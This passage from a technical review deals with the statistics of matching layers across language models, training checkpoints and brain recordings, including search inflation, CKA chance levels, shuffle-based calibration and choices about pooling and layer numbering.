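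A search over token shifts can also produce false matches. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measured how strongly the activation at the last token of a text correlates with activations at earlier tokens, using 500 texts and five language models. In the shallowest layers, the correlation faded within a few tokens. In the deepest layers, it levelled off and stayed above zero across the whole text, because the activations at all tokens of a text share a constant component. Two deep layers could therefore match at almost any token shift because their vectors come from the same text. Subtracting each text's mean vector before scoring should remove much of this effect.

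### Training step

Two training runs may reach the same stage after different numbers of steps. The simplest way to compare them is to pair equal steps anyway. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), for example, does this at 29 selected steps for pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their random seed, to track how well their individual axes match. If one run develops faster than the other, pairing equal steps can make a delay look like a lasting difference.

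Shah and Khosla extended multi-level optimal transport to search for matching training steps. They took 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from each of two Pythia-14M models trained with different seeds. The checkpoints cover step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. For each of the 23,716 pairs of checkpoints, they matched neurons and layers as before and recorded the total cost. They then solved a third transport problem to match the checkpoints.

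The resulting map was roughly diagonal, so checkpoints matched others from a similar stage of training. Choosing the best match for each checkpoint independently gave no clear order. Shah and Khosla call the experiment a proof of concept and do not measure numerically how close the map is to the diagonal.

The plan is one-to-one, as it is for models of equal depth, so it can't show that one model learns twice as fast as the other. That would require matching the slower model's first 100 checkpoints to the faster model's first 50. Also, only 11 of the 154 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so the map contains little information about early training.

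Two runs can also produce a diagonal without passing through the same stages. Suppose each pair is scored only by the squared difference between two numbers, one from each model, and both numbers rise steadily during training. The plan with the lowest total score would match the lowest number with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on. This produces a perfect diagonal even if one number rises much faster than the other.

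One could test for this by dropping the first 20 checkpoints of one run and the last 20 of the other. If the costs reflect specific stages, and the two runs develop at the same pace, the plan should still match equal steps where both runs include them. If the plan only matches by rank, it will be off by 20 checkpoints throughout.

### Brain response time

Neuroscientists have used a similar sweep to compare a language model's layers with the timing of brain activity. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded from nine epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted for medical reasons, seven of whom had electrodes in the regions of interest. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words, and GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, processed the transcript. The analysis had four steps:

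1. For each word, save the model's vector at every layer and reduce it to 50 numbers.
2. For each electrode, fit a linear map from these numbers to the brain signal at a given lag. The lags run from 2,000 milliseconds before the word begins to 2,000 milliseconds after, in steps of 25.
3. Measure the correlation between the predicted and actual signals for words left out of the fit.
4. Average the correlations over a region's electrodes, and find the lag at which each layer predicts best.

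Each region's result is a table with 48 rows, one per layer, and 161 columns, one per lag. If the brain and the model go through similar stages in a similar order, deeper layers should have later peaks. Goldstein and colleagues tested this by correlating layer index with peak lag. The table below gives their rank correlations for the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly and the 1,808 that were not among its five most likely guesses.

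| Brain region | Electrodes | Correctly predicted words | Words outside the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The first region in the table is close to the early auditory cortex and showed no orderly sequence. The spread was widest in the temporal pole, where the peak for correctly predicted words moved from about 100 milliseconds before word onset for layer 1 to about 400 milliseconds after onset for layer 48. The inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, had the most consistent result across the two sets of words. Goldstein and colleagues also replicated the finding with Llama 2.

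The correlations are high, but their reported significance overstates the evidence. The tests treat the 48 layers as independent observations, although neighbouring layers are very similar and should have similar peak lags. If the layers carried only as much information as five independent observations, a correlation of 0.85 (the ordinary correlation for the inferior frontal gyrus) would have a p-value of about 0.07. Goldstein and colleagues also shuffled the layer indices 100,000 times, but shuffling destroys the similarity between neighbours, so the test underestimates how often high correlations arise by chance. It even gave a p-value below 0.02 for the middle superior temporal gyrus, where they saw no clear temporal structure. Layer still had a significant effect on lag in a model that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients, which is better evidence.

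The sequence might also have a simpler cause. Goldstein and colleagues took each word's vector from the model's output at the previous word, to avoid using a word before the patient had heard it. Early layers may therefore mostly represent the previous word, and late layers the upcoming one, which the patient hears later. To test this, they created artificial layers by blending the first and last layers' vectors in varying proportions. Layer index and lag were significantly more correlated in the real layers than in the artificial ones. This is evidence against a simple blend, but a more complicated transition from one word to the next could still explain part of the pattern.

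*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports a similar match in timing, using about 270,000 words and nine layers of Llama-3-8B spread from 10% to 90% of its depth. The match held for predictable and surprising words. Models with a closer match in timing also tended to predict brain activity better (a correlation of 0.54).

Critics of related work have focused on lags before a word begins, where some researchers take successful prediction as a sign that the brain anticipates the word. The commentary *Language Models* describes how Schönmann and colleagues tested this idea with a passive system that represents only the current word. The system also seemed to predict upcoming words, because neighbouring words in natural language carry information about one another. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) likewise concludes that such early signals do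 not show that the brain activates a word in advance. Goldstein and colleagues accept that their negative lags could reflect either anticipation or earlier context. The criticism makes the absolute lags harder to interpret but doesn't refute the order of the peaks.

### Slow drift and circular shifts

Brain signals and model activations both change slowly, and two slowly changing series can correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. For example, two series that both rise for the first half of a recording and fall for the second will correlate strongly. Collecting thousands of samples does not help much to rule out such a match, because each sample is nearly the same as the one before it.

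For simple series in which each value has a correlation of a with the one before it in the first series, and b in the second, n samples are worth roughly

n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent ones. With 1,000 samples and a = b = 0.99, that is only about 10. Unrelated series would then often have correlations of 0.3 or more in either direction. A sweep over lags makes this worse, because it picks the highest of many such correlations.

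A circular shift breaks the connection between two series while keeping the slow changes within each one. The researcher moves a block from the end of one series to its beginning, so that 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 becomes 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 after a shift of three. They then repeat the entire analysis, including the search over layers and lags, and record the best score. The best scores from many shifts form a null distribution to compare with the score from the unshifted data. Each shift has to be much longer than both the largest lag in the sweep and the time over which either series stays correlated with itself.

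The method can fail in several ways:

- **Trends.** Two straight lines that rise throughout a recording have a correlation of 1. After a circular shift of between 10% and 90% of the recording, their correlation is at most 0.46, because the shifted line has a sudden drop in it. The original correlation would look highly significant even though the lines share only a trend.
- **Short recordings.** If a signal drifts over about three minutes, a 30-minute recording provides only about ten independent shifts. Trying thousands of shifts adds almost no information.
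- **Repeating inputs.** If the stimulus repeats every minute, a shift of one minute restores the match. The null scores are then too high, and the test can miss a real connection.

Goldstein and colleagues used a related method to choose their electrodes. They randomised the phases of each electrode's signal, which preserves its autocorrelation but breaks its connection to the words, and kept the highest score over all lags and electrodes. A circular shift of the words against the brain signal could be a stricter null for the order of the peaks, because it would keep neighbouring layers similar. But it would also remove the brain's response to the words, so it couldn't test the more interesting possibility that the brain responds to the words but every layer peaks at the same lag.

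Passing the test shows that two series are connected in time, but the connection may be much less specific than a match between words. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) matched scalp recordings to a language model's activations for words. Accuracy rose with layer depth, but so did the score of a control that used each word's earlier neighbours. The paper attributes this to the words' shared context and counts only the gap between the two scores as evidence about individual words.

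For tokens, a circular shift within each text provides a similar control. The shift preserves the text's shared offset, so the null distribution includes any similarity from the text as a whole. Only a score above the null distribution suggests that individual tokens correspond.

### Loop iterations as depth

A looped model applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so a layer's number no longer identifies a stage of processing. One also needs to know the iteration. If P layers come before the loop and the loop contains R layers, the r-th of them in iteration t has an unrolled index of

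u = P + (t − 1) × R + r

If two layers come before a four-layer loop, the third loop layer in the fifth iteration has an unrolled index u of 2 + (4 × 4) + 3 = 21. A researcher can then build a similarity matrix between the looped model and an ordinary model, using u in place of the looped model's layer index.

Relative depth works less well for looped models that can run for different numbers of iterations. If the model receives no information about the total, the state after iteration 4 is the same in an 8-iteration run as in a 16-iteration run, even though it is halfway through the first and a quarter of the way through the second. Matching by relative depth would instead pair it with the state after iteration 8 of the longer run.

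Reusing weights could also create repeated bands in the matrix. If a loop layer does similar work in every iteration, an ordinary layer that resembles it in one iteration may resemble it again in the next, R unrolled layers later. An offset sweep would then have several peaks, R layers apart. If the state settles after a few iterations, the remaining iterations will form a uniform block.

Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a brain region may be closer to a recurrent model, which reuses its connections over time, than to a stack of different layers. They mention universal transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, as one candidate and leave the comparison to future studies.

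For such models, dynamical similarity analysis can also compare the rule that takes the state from one step to the next. It fits a linear rule to each model's sequence of states and compares the fitted rules. CKA compares only the shape of the sequences, so its score does not change if the steps are reordered in the same way for both models. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, trained recurrent networks on different parts of a task before the full task. Of the three scores they tried, only dynamical similarity analysis ranked these networks in the expected order of similarity to networks trained on the full task from the start. Their settings combined 33 states taken six steps apart, spanning 192 steps. A loop with eight iterations is far too short for those settings, so the method would need much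 shorter delays.

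## Chance matches produced by searching over layers

Most of the methods described so far report the best of many scores, such as the highest cell in a similarity matrix, the best offset in a sweep or the best-scoring alignment path. Even if two models have nothing in common, some pairs of layers will score higher than others by chance, and a search will find them. Search inflation is the rise in the best score that comes only from trying more candidates.

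### How much a search raises the best score

Suppose that M layer pairs have chance scores drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let Z be the number of standard deviations by which the highest score exceeds μ. Four steps limit how large Z can be on average:

1. Pick any positive number t. Z is one of the M standardised scores z, so e^(tZ) is one of the M terms e^(tz) and can't exceed their sum.
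2. For a standardised Gaussian score, e^(tz) averages e^(t²/2). The average of e^(tZ) is therefore at most M · e^(t²/2).
3. The exponential curve bends upwards, so e raised to t times the average of Z is at most the average of e^(tZ).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that Z averages at most (ln M)/t + t/2. This limit is lowest at t = √(2 ln M), where it equals √(2 ln M).

In the original units, this gives

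average best score ≤ μ + σ · √(2 ln M)

Gröger and colleagues prove a similar bound, with a larger constant, for any score with a fixed minimum and maximum, including CKA and the neighbour score. The table shows the Gaussian bound for several searches and the approximate average of Z if all the scores are independent.

| Search | Candidates | Bound on Z | Average Z if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
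| One pair chosen in advance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs, 12 by 12 layers | 144 | 3.15 | 2.6 |
| All pairs, 32 by 42 layers | 1,344 | 3.80 | 3.3 |
| All offsets, 32 and 42 layers | 73 | 2.93 | 2.4 |

The last row is in units of the standard deviation of an offset's average, which is usually smaller than that of a single cell. For an average over 32 independent cells, it is less than a fifth as large, so the sweep inflates the raw score much less than a search over single cells does. This assumes the sweep requires a minimum overlap between the two models' layers, since averages over the few pairs at its ends vary much more.

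The bound grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 144 candidates to 1,344 adds only 0.65 standard deviations. Dynamic time warping has far more candidates. A 28 × 48 matrix has nearly ten trillion shortest paths, which gives a bound of 7.7 standard deviations of a path average. The true inflation is much lower because so many paths share cells.

The bound holds for real layers because none of the four steps assumes that the scores are independent. But neighbouring layers are often similar, and the bound overstates the inflation when many scores are nearly the same. If the 32 layers of one model formed 8 groups of identical layers, and the 42 layers of the other formed 10, there would be only 80 different scores, and the bound would fall from 3.80 to 2.96. Real layers aren't identical, so the effective number of trials can't be counted this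 way.

How much this inflation matters depends on σ. Wolfram and Schein derived the chance distribution of the neighbour score for 2,048 texts and k = 10, treating the texts as independent. Its mean is about 0.0049 and its standard deviation about 0.0005. Searching 1,344 pairs would therefore raise the best chance score to at most about 0.0067. A score of 0.4 would be some 800 standard deviations above the mean, so search inflation cannot explain it. Inflation matters more when there are few inputs or when the best scores being compared differ only slightly.

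### Wide layers and few inputs

CKA also has a chance level well above 0 for a single pair of wide layers, before any search. Its numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between each neuron in the first layer and each neuron in the second. If two neurons are unrelated and each has variance 1, their covariance over n inputs averages 0, but its square averages 1/(n − 1). Squares are never negative, so for layers with d and d′ independent neurons, they add up to d · d′/(n − 1) on average.

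Dividing by CKA's denominator gives, for two equally wide layers of independent noise, a chance level of about

d / (n + d)

This is close to d/n when there are many more inputs than neurons. With 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs, it is 0.80.

The score is so high because CKA compares two tables of dot products, one for each layer, and both have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so an input's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot product with any other input. The tables therefore line up well even though the layers don't share a pattern of which inputs are alike.

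Width also makes similar models harder to distinguish from unrelated ones. If the true CKA, with unlimited inputs, were 0.25, the measured value with the same 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs would be about 0.85, barely higher than the 0.80 for unrelated layers. Gröger and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of inputs, the measured value in a model of this kind approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

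The neighbour score doesn't have this problem, because each input has exactly k neighbours however wide the layer is. Its chance level is k/(n − 1), which is 0.0098 for k = 10 and n = 1,024 inputs.

Real activations usually vary along fewer effective dimensions than their width suggests, which lowers the chance level of CKA. However, a large dataset doesn't always remove the problem. Duraphe and colleagues replaced the final outputs of 31 models for 45,000 astronomical objects with random matrices of the same shape. CKA between the random matrices was on average 10% of its original value. Procrustes similarity, which measures how well one set of points fits another after rotation, was 34% of its original value. The neighbour score, corrected for chance, fell to 0.02% of its original value.

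Larger models are usually wider and deeper. Greater width raises the CKA expected by chance in every cell of the matrix, and greater depth adds more cells to search. The best CKA score can therefore rise with model size even if the models are not becoming more alike.

### Shuffling the inputs and repeating the search

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and search together. They measure how high the best score gets when the rows of the two models' activation matrices no longer belong to the same inputs:

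1. Compute the full similarity matrix and record its highest score, T.
2. Put the inputs of model B in a random order. Use the same order for every layer of B, and leave model A unchanged.
3. Recompute the full similarity matrix and record its highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with K different random orders. Gröger and colleagues use between 200 and 500.
5. Count how many of the shuffled maxima are at least as high as T. The p-value is (1 + count) / (K + 1).
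6. Put T and the shuffled maxima together in order of size and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5%. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

If the models are unrelated, the true pairing is another random pairing, and T is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 values. This holds for any similarity score and any search, provided that steps 1 and 3 use the same score and the same search. For example, to calibrate an offset sweep, one records the highest offset average instead of the highest cell.

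Dividing by 1 − τ in step 6 compensates for width compressing the range of scores. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the measured score was 0.85 and the chance level was 0.80. If the threshold τ is close to 0.80, the calibrated score is about (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 0.25.

Using the same shuffled order for every layer of B preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. If each layer had its own random order, the columns of the shuffled matrix would vary independently, which would increase the effective number of trials. The shuffled maxima would then be too high, and the test could miss a real relationship. With one common order, the researcher does not have to estimate how many independent trials the matrix contains.

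Giving each cell its own threshold and then taking the highest corrected score does not correct for the search. A 5% threshold lets through one unrelated cell in 20, or about 67 cells in a 32 × 42 matrix, and the search picks the best of them. Tightening each cell's threshold to 0.05/1,344 would correct for the search, but it is too strict when many cells are nearly the same. It would also require almost 27,000 shuffles, since K shuffles can't produce a p-value below 1/(K + 1).

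Gröger and colleagues showed the difference with pairs of artificial models made of independent noise. The models had between 2 and 128 layers, and each layer had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. The highest CKA rose with the number of layers, both without correction and when they corrected each cell separately. It stayed flat when they corrected the maximum itself.

The procedure takes little compute for CKA and the neighbour score because shuffling doesn't change the relationships among inputs within a model. The tables of dot products or neighbours are computed once, and each shuffle only relabels them. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles for linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per layer pair, or 27 seconds for a 32 × 42 matrix.

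Shuffling mainly requires that the inputs be interchangeable when the models are unrelated. Paragraphs drawn from the same few articles are not interchangeable because they form groups, and shuffling them one by one overstates the number of independent observations. Gröger and colleagues recommend preserving the groups, for example by exchanging whole articles, much as a circular shift preserves slow changes in a time series.

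### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after calibration

Huh and colleagues hypothesize that neural networks come to represent the world in the same way as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence included the finding that better language models were more similar to vision models. Since Huh and colleagues used the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of models, both search and width could have contributed to this trend.

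Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 images with captions. They took the highest score over all layers for each pair, then correlated these scores with the language models' capability, before and after calibration:

| Similarity score | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
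| CKA with an analytical bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in the neighbour score is almost unchanged, as expected from its low chance level. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs they place close together, but that the evidence for convergence in overall geometry largely disappears. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

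The CKA correlation of 0.45, however, neither establishes a remaining trend nor rules one out. The 204 pairs contain only 12 language models, so capability takes only 12 values, and with 12 independent points a correlation of 0.45 would have a p-value of about 0.14. The models also remained related after calibration, with all 204 pairs scoring significantly above chance on both CKA and the neighbour score, mostly with the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow.

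Two replies from 2026 dispute what the surviving similarity means. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that the neighbour score isn't very local with only 1,024 inputs, because ten neighbours are about 1% of the collection and an image's nearest neighbour may be only loosely related to it. They kept the same 1,024 image–text pairs as queries but searched for neighbours among 15 million. For one vision model and one language model, the score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between two models of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew, and so did agreement between vision and language when k was kept at 1% of the collection.

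Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share broad categories but not fine detail, and that the "local" similarity that remains after calibration and the "global" similarity that disappears both reflect this coarse overlap. Shuffling can't settle whether they are right, because it detects a relationship between the models without measuring how detailed that relationship is. Even 0.008 is far above chance for 15 million candidates.

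*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calibration but rejects the contrast between local and global. CKA and the neighbour score differ in scale, but they also differ in what they measure. CKA depends on how similar inputs are, while the neighbour score depends only on which inputs are close. To separate these two differences, the paper builds a score from the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two layers' trees have in common.

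After calibration, overlap between the trees generally increased with capability, as the neighbour score did. You et al. then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. The more heavily they penalised these differences, the weaker the trend became for both trees and neighbours. They conclude that models match in which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less in the distances between those inputs.

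The tree also partly reflects local structure, though, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree. Some of the rise in overlap may therefore come from the same local agreement that the neighbour score measures. The conclusion about distances doesn't depend on this. Gröger and colleagues similarly found that most pairs no longer scored above chance when they narrowed CKA's kernel until only very close inputs affected the score.

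### Related models without matching layers

Duraphe and colleagues used a similar correction in their study of astronomical surveys. For each comparison, they computed one neighbour score per layer and kept the highest. They repeated this search on 9,999 random pairings of the objects. All 139 comparisons remained significant after a Holm correction, which adjusts for the number of tests.

The researchers needed thousands of shuffles because the Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. There were 175 tests, including comparisons that the researchers later excluded. The smallest p-value that 9,999 shuffles can give is 0.0001, which becomes 0.0175 after correction. With 999 shuffles, the smallest corrected p-value would have been 0.175, and no comparison could have passed.

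Every comparison in both studies passed, so passing is not strong evidence of anything specific. With hundreds or thousands of inputs, the test can detect a very weak relationship, and even untrained models may have one. A wide random linear map roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so two untrained networks given the same texts could show the same clusters. Gröger and colleagues found no calibrated similarity between random networks given the same random vectors, but random vectors have little structure to preserve.

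The test also can't identify which layers correspond. Shuffling the inputs breaks every match, so the shuffled scores show what to expect if no layer of A is related to any layer of B. If all layers of both models were equally similar, every offset would score higher than the shuffled baseline, even though no offset was better than the others.

Wolfram and Schein found a pattern close to this when they gave their models 2,048 strings of 100 random characters. Early and late layers grouped strings by their last few characters, so strings ending in "Uc", for example, were close to each other. Early layers of one model therefore resembled both the early and late layers of another, while the middle layers were dissimilar. The matrices had no diagonal, even though the models were clearly related on these inputs.

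### Testing for a diagonal

A test of whether layers correspond needs a null distribution that keeps the overall level of similarity but scrambles its arrangement in the matrix. Wolfram and Schein did this for the diagonal band mentioned earlier, which runs between the same-index and counting-back matches. A t-test comparing the cells inside the band with those outside it gave p-values of at most 0.0000008 for every pair of models. But a t-test assumes that the cells are independent, and neighbouring cells are not, because they share a layer or involve adjacent ones, so a 32 × 42 matrix contains far fewer than 1,344 independent pieces of evidence.

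Wolfram and Schein therefore used a block bootstrap, which moves patches of the matrix instead of single cells:

1. Draw a random 5 × 5 block from the matrix. Blocks may overlap, and a block that runs past one edge continues at the opposite edge.
2. Keep drawing blocks, with repeats allowed, and place them side by side until they fill a new matrix of the original size.
3. Calculate the difference between the averages inside and outside the band.
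4. Repeat this 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of new matrices with a difference at least as large as the original one.

The new matrices keep the similarity between adjacent cells but lose any large-scale pattern. The largest p-value over all pairs of models was 0.00484, about 6,000 times the value from the t-test. With 10 × 10 blocks, the largest p-value rose to 0.0154, so the result depends somewhat on how far the similarity between neighbouring layers extends. Larger blocks preserve more of this similarity, but a 16-layer model has room for few separate blocks of that size.

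Every pair still passed at the 5% level, which is good evidence that similarity depends on position in the network. The test measures this dependence less precisely when the band is wider. For two models with 32 layers each, the band is a single diagonal covering 3% of the matrix. For models with 32 and 42 layers it covers 26%, and for 32 and 80 layers it covers 61%. In the last case, the cells outside the band form two triangles in opposite corners, which mostly pair early layers of one model with late layers of the other. The models can then pass just because the early layers of one don't resemble the late layers of the other.

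A block pattern could also pass the test. If the early halves of two models resembled each other and the late halves did too, the average could be significantly higher inside the band even if no individual layer had a specific counterpart. The test also doesn't compare offsets, since every offset from 0 to the difference in depth lies inside the band.

### Choosing an offset on some inputs and scoring it on others

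To find out whether one offset really beats its neighbours, a researcher can choose it on one set of inputs and score it on another:

1. Divide the inputs at random into a selection set and a test set of equal size, keeping related inputs, such as paragraphs from one article, in the same set.
2. On the selection set, compute the similarity matrix, run the whole sweep and note the best offset.
3. On the test set, compute the average similarity at that offset and at the rivals of interest, such as offset 0 and the offsets on either side.
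4. Compare these averages, without choosing again.

In the invented example with 4 and 6 layers, offset +1 averaged 0.650 on the selection inputs and offset +2 averaged 0.600. If they averaged 0.63 and 0.62 on the test set, offset +1's lead would shrink from 0.05 to 0.01. The test set is unlikely to share the peculiarities of the selection inputs that helped offset +1 score highest, so the search doesn't inflate its test average.

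Layer width still inflates CKA when it is computed on half of the inputs. For layers of noise with 4,096 neurons, halving the inputs from 2,048 to 1,024 raises the chance level of CKA from 0.67 to 0.80. CKA scores from half of the inputs therefore can't be compared with scores from the full set, but offsets scored on the same test set can be compared with each other if all layers within each model have the same width.

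Duraphe and colleagues kept selection and testing separate in this way when they chose layers for predicting physical properties. In each round, they fitted the predictors on about 60% of the objects, used two separate sets of 10% to choose layers by two criteria, and tested the choices on the remaining 20%. In another experiment, they divided the objects by position in the sky and discarded the strips next to each test strip, so that neighbouring objects weren't on both sides of the split.

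A held-out score does not show how precisely the data locate the best offset. This can be estimated by repeating the sweep on many random halves of the input set and recording which offset scores highest each time. If +1 scores highest 70% of the time and +2 does 26% of the time, a reasonable 95% interval runs from +1 to +2. Random halves avoid the repeated inputs found in ordinary bootstrap samples. Two copies of an input are each other's nearest neighbours in both models, which artificially raises the neighbour score. For simple averages, results from random halves also vary around the full-set result about as much as results from new full-size sets would vary around the true value.

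Duraphe and colleagues used a different method to identify the best layer, which would also work for offsets. They resampled the objects 2,000 times, using the same sample at every layer, and drew a band around the curve of scores that allows for uncertainty at all layers together. Their "peak set" contains every layer whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit of any layer. Suppose such a band extended 0.03 on each side of the averages in the invented sweep. It would run from 0.62 to 0.68 at offset +1 and from 0.57 to 0.63 at offset +2, so both offsets would be in the peak set. Offset 0 would be excluded because its upper limit, 0.605, is below 0.62.

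The width of such an interval affects how to read a table of best matches. In Duraphe and colleagues' comparisons between surveys, layers with the same number matched best in 34 of 36 models for the Legacy Surveys but only 14 of 36 for the James Webb Space Telescope, which had the fewest objects, 929. Noise in locating the peak could explain some of that gap, but the number of objects is probably not the main reason, because a third dataset, COSMOS-Web, had 56,322 objects and a similarly low rate, 15 of 31.

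These intervals account only for the choice of inputs. If a researcher retrained both models from new random starting weights, the best offset might fall outside the interval. To include that variation, a researcher would need to train several copies of each model and compute the interval by resampling both the copies and the inputs.

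## Analysis choices that move the best match

Shuffled inputs and held-out data test the result of one analysis. Before running it, the researcher chooses how to number the layers, where to read their activations, how to reduce each text to one vector, and which texts to use. These choices can move the best offset by several layers, and a few can produce a match where none exists.

### Numbering the layers

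Wolfram and Schein number the layers from 1 to L and leave out the embedding output. Much software returns a list with the embedding output first, then the L layers. If a researcher keeps that first entry for model A, drops it for model B and compares positions in the two lists, every offset is one too low.

The formula for relative depth matters more when the models differ greatly in depth. Dividing the layer index l by the number of layers L pairs layer 1 of a 16-layer model with layer 5 of an 80-layer one. Another reasonable formula, (l − 1)/(L − 1), puts the first layer at 0 and the last at 1, so it pairs layer 1 with layer 1. The first formula pairs layer 8 with layer 40, while the second pairs it with layer 38. Both pair the last layer with the last layer.

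Rounding to the nearest layer adds an error of up to half a layer, enough to change the average in the invented example with 4 and 6 layers. When a 32-layer model is compared with an 80-layer one, every odd-numbered layer of the smaller model falls exactly halfway between two layers of the larger. Python's standard rounding function rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2, 7.5 becomes 8 and 12.5 becomes 12, and the error alternates in direction from one odd layer to the next.

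Including the embedding output in the search can change the result much more. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) gave identical English text to DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B and found very close agreement in the first layers (*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*). A search over the whole matrix could therefore select the two embedding outputs, a match that would mainly show that both models had received the same words. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) makes better use of the embedding output (layer 0), as a baseline for how well word vectors without context predict brain activity.

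If the researcher keeps only the last token, layer 0 can match by accident. In models that do not add position information to the embedding, all texts ending in a full stop have the same layer 0 vector. These texts are all equally close to each other, so a program that breaks ties by input order will select nearly the same neighbours in both models. The neighbour score can then be close to 1 even though the layers contain no information about the texts beyond their final token.

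### Before or after a sublayer

A transformer layer usually has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each token separately. Each adds an update to the residual stream. A researcher who reads the residual stream after attention in model A but at the end of the layer in model B introduces a shift of half a layer.

For the ReSi benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues read activations only after complete transformer or residual blocks. Inside a block, some information bypasses the reading point through a skip connection, so the recorded vector may be incomplete. Wolfram and Schein also read at the end of each layer. Reading the updates that blocks add is equally legitimate, but it can move the best match to an earlier layer, as it usually did in the astronomical models of Duraphe and colleagues.

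Some libraries return the last layer's vectors after the model's final normalisation, but all earlier layers' vectors without it. Normalisation rescales each input's vector separately, which can change CKA. The last row or column of the similarity matrix may then differ from its neighbours only because of the final normalisation.

### Last token or average

*PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 ways to reduce a text's token vectors to a single vector. They include averaging only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, or only the tokens in named entities, and weighting each token by the attention it receives. Image networks require a similar choice, since a layer's output is often a grid. Klabunde and colleagues averaged such grids down to 7 × 7 positions when comparing layers. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) kept only the value at the centre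 of each channel.

Pooling can move an offset. Suppose two models both identify the subject of a sentence by layer 6, at the subject's own token. Model A copies this information to the last token at layer 10, and model B does so at layer 14. An average over all tokens might match the models at offset 0, while the last token alone would match them at +4. Both results would be correct, but the first reflects where the models identify the subject, and the second reflects where they copy that information to the last token.

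Acevedo and colleagues compared pooling methods on English sentences from novels and their Italian translations, processed separately by DeepSeek-V3. They measured agreement between layers with the Information Imbalance, which is based on each input's nearest neighbour in one layer and that neighbour's rank by distance in the other. These ranks are averaged and scaled so that 0 means close agreement and 1 is the chance level. Averaging the last several tokens gave better agreement than using the last token alone or joining the tokens' vectors end to end. All three methods found the closest agreement in the central layers, so pooling affected how closely the layers agreed more than which layers agreed best. But the experiment compared layers with equal numbers in a single model, so it could not reveal an offset between models.

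They also removed the last two tokens of every sentence because these were consistently punctuation marks, which made the representations similar for trivial reasons. This problem is easy to miss in a study that keeps only the last token.

In other studies, the best pooling method varies. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), averaging over a language model's generated tokens gave the best match with vision models under both CKA and the neighbour score. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) used a linear classifier to detect rhetorical questions and compared pooling methods across the layers of two large language models. On one dataset, averaging the last few tokens often did as well as using the last token alone in the middle layers, but on another it often did worse. A higher similarity score doesn't make a pooling method correct, because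 an average may score higher just by emphasising the general topic of each text.

### Centering and dominant dimensions

CKA subtracts each column's mean before comparing layers, but cosine distance, which many studies use to find neighbours, does not. Suppose a layer's mean vector is (0, 10), and three inputs lie at (2, 10), (1, 10) and (2, 11). The first input's nearest neighbour by angle is the third, about 1 degree away. Subtracting the mean moves the inputs to (2, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), so the second becomes the nearest, at 0 degrees. If the residual streams of two models contain large constant vectors, centering could change many neighbour sets and therefore the best match.

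Centering does not remove a dimension that varies far more than the rest. Take two layers with 1,001 dimensions each. One dimension has variance 100 and is identical in both layers. The other 1,000 have variance 1 and are unrelated. With unlimited inputs,

CKA = 100² / (100² + 1,000 × 1²) ≈ 0.91

Rescaling every dimension to variance 1 lowers CKA to 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If the shared dimension first appears at layer 3 of model A and layer 6 of model B and persists in later layers, the CKA matrix computed without rescaling will contain a block of high values whose corner lies at offset +3, regardless of the other dimensions.

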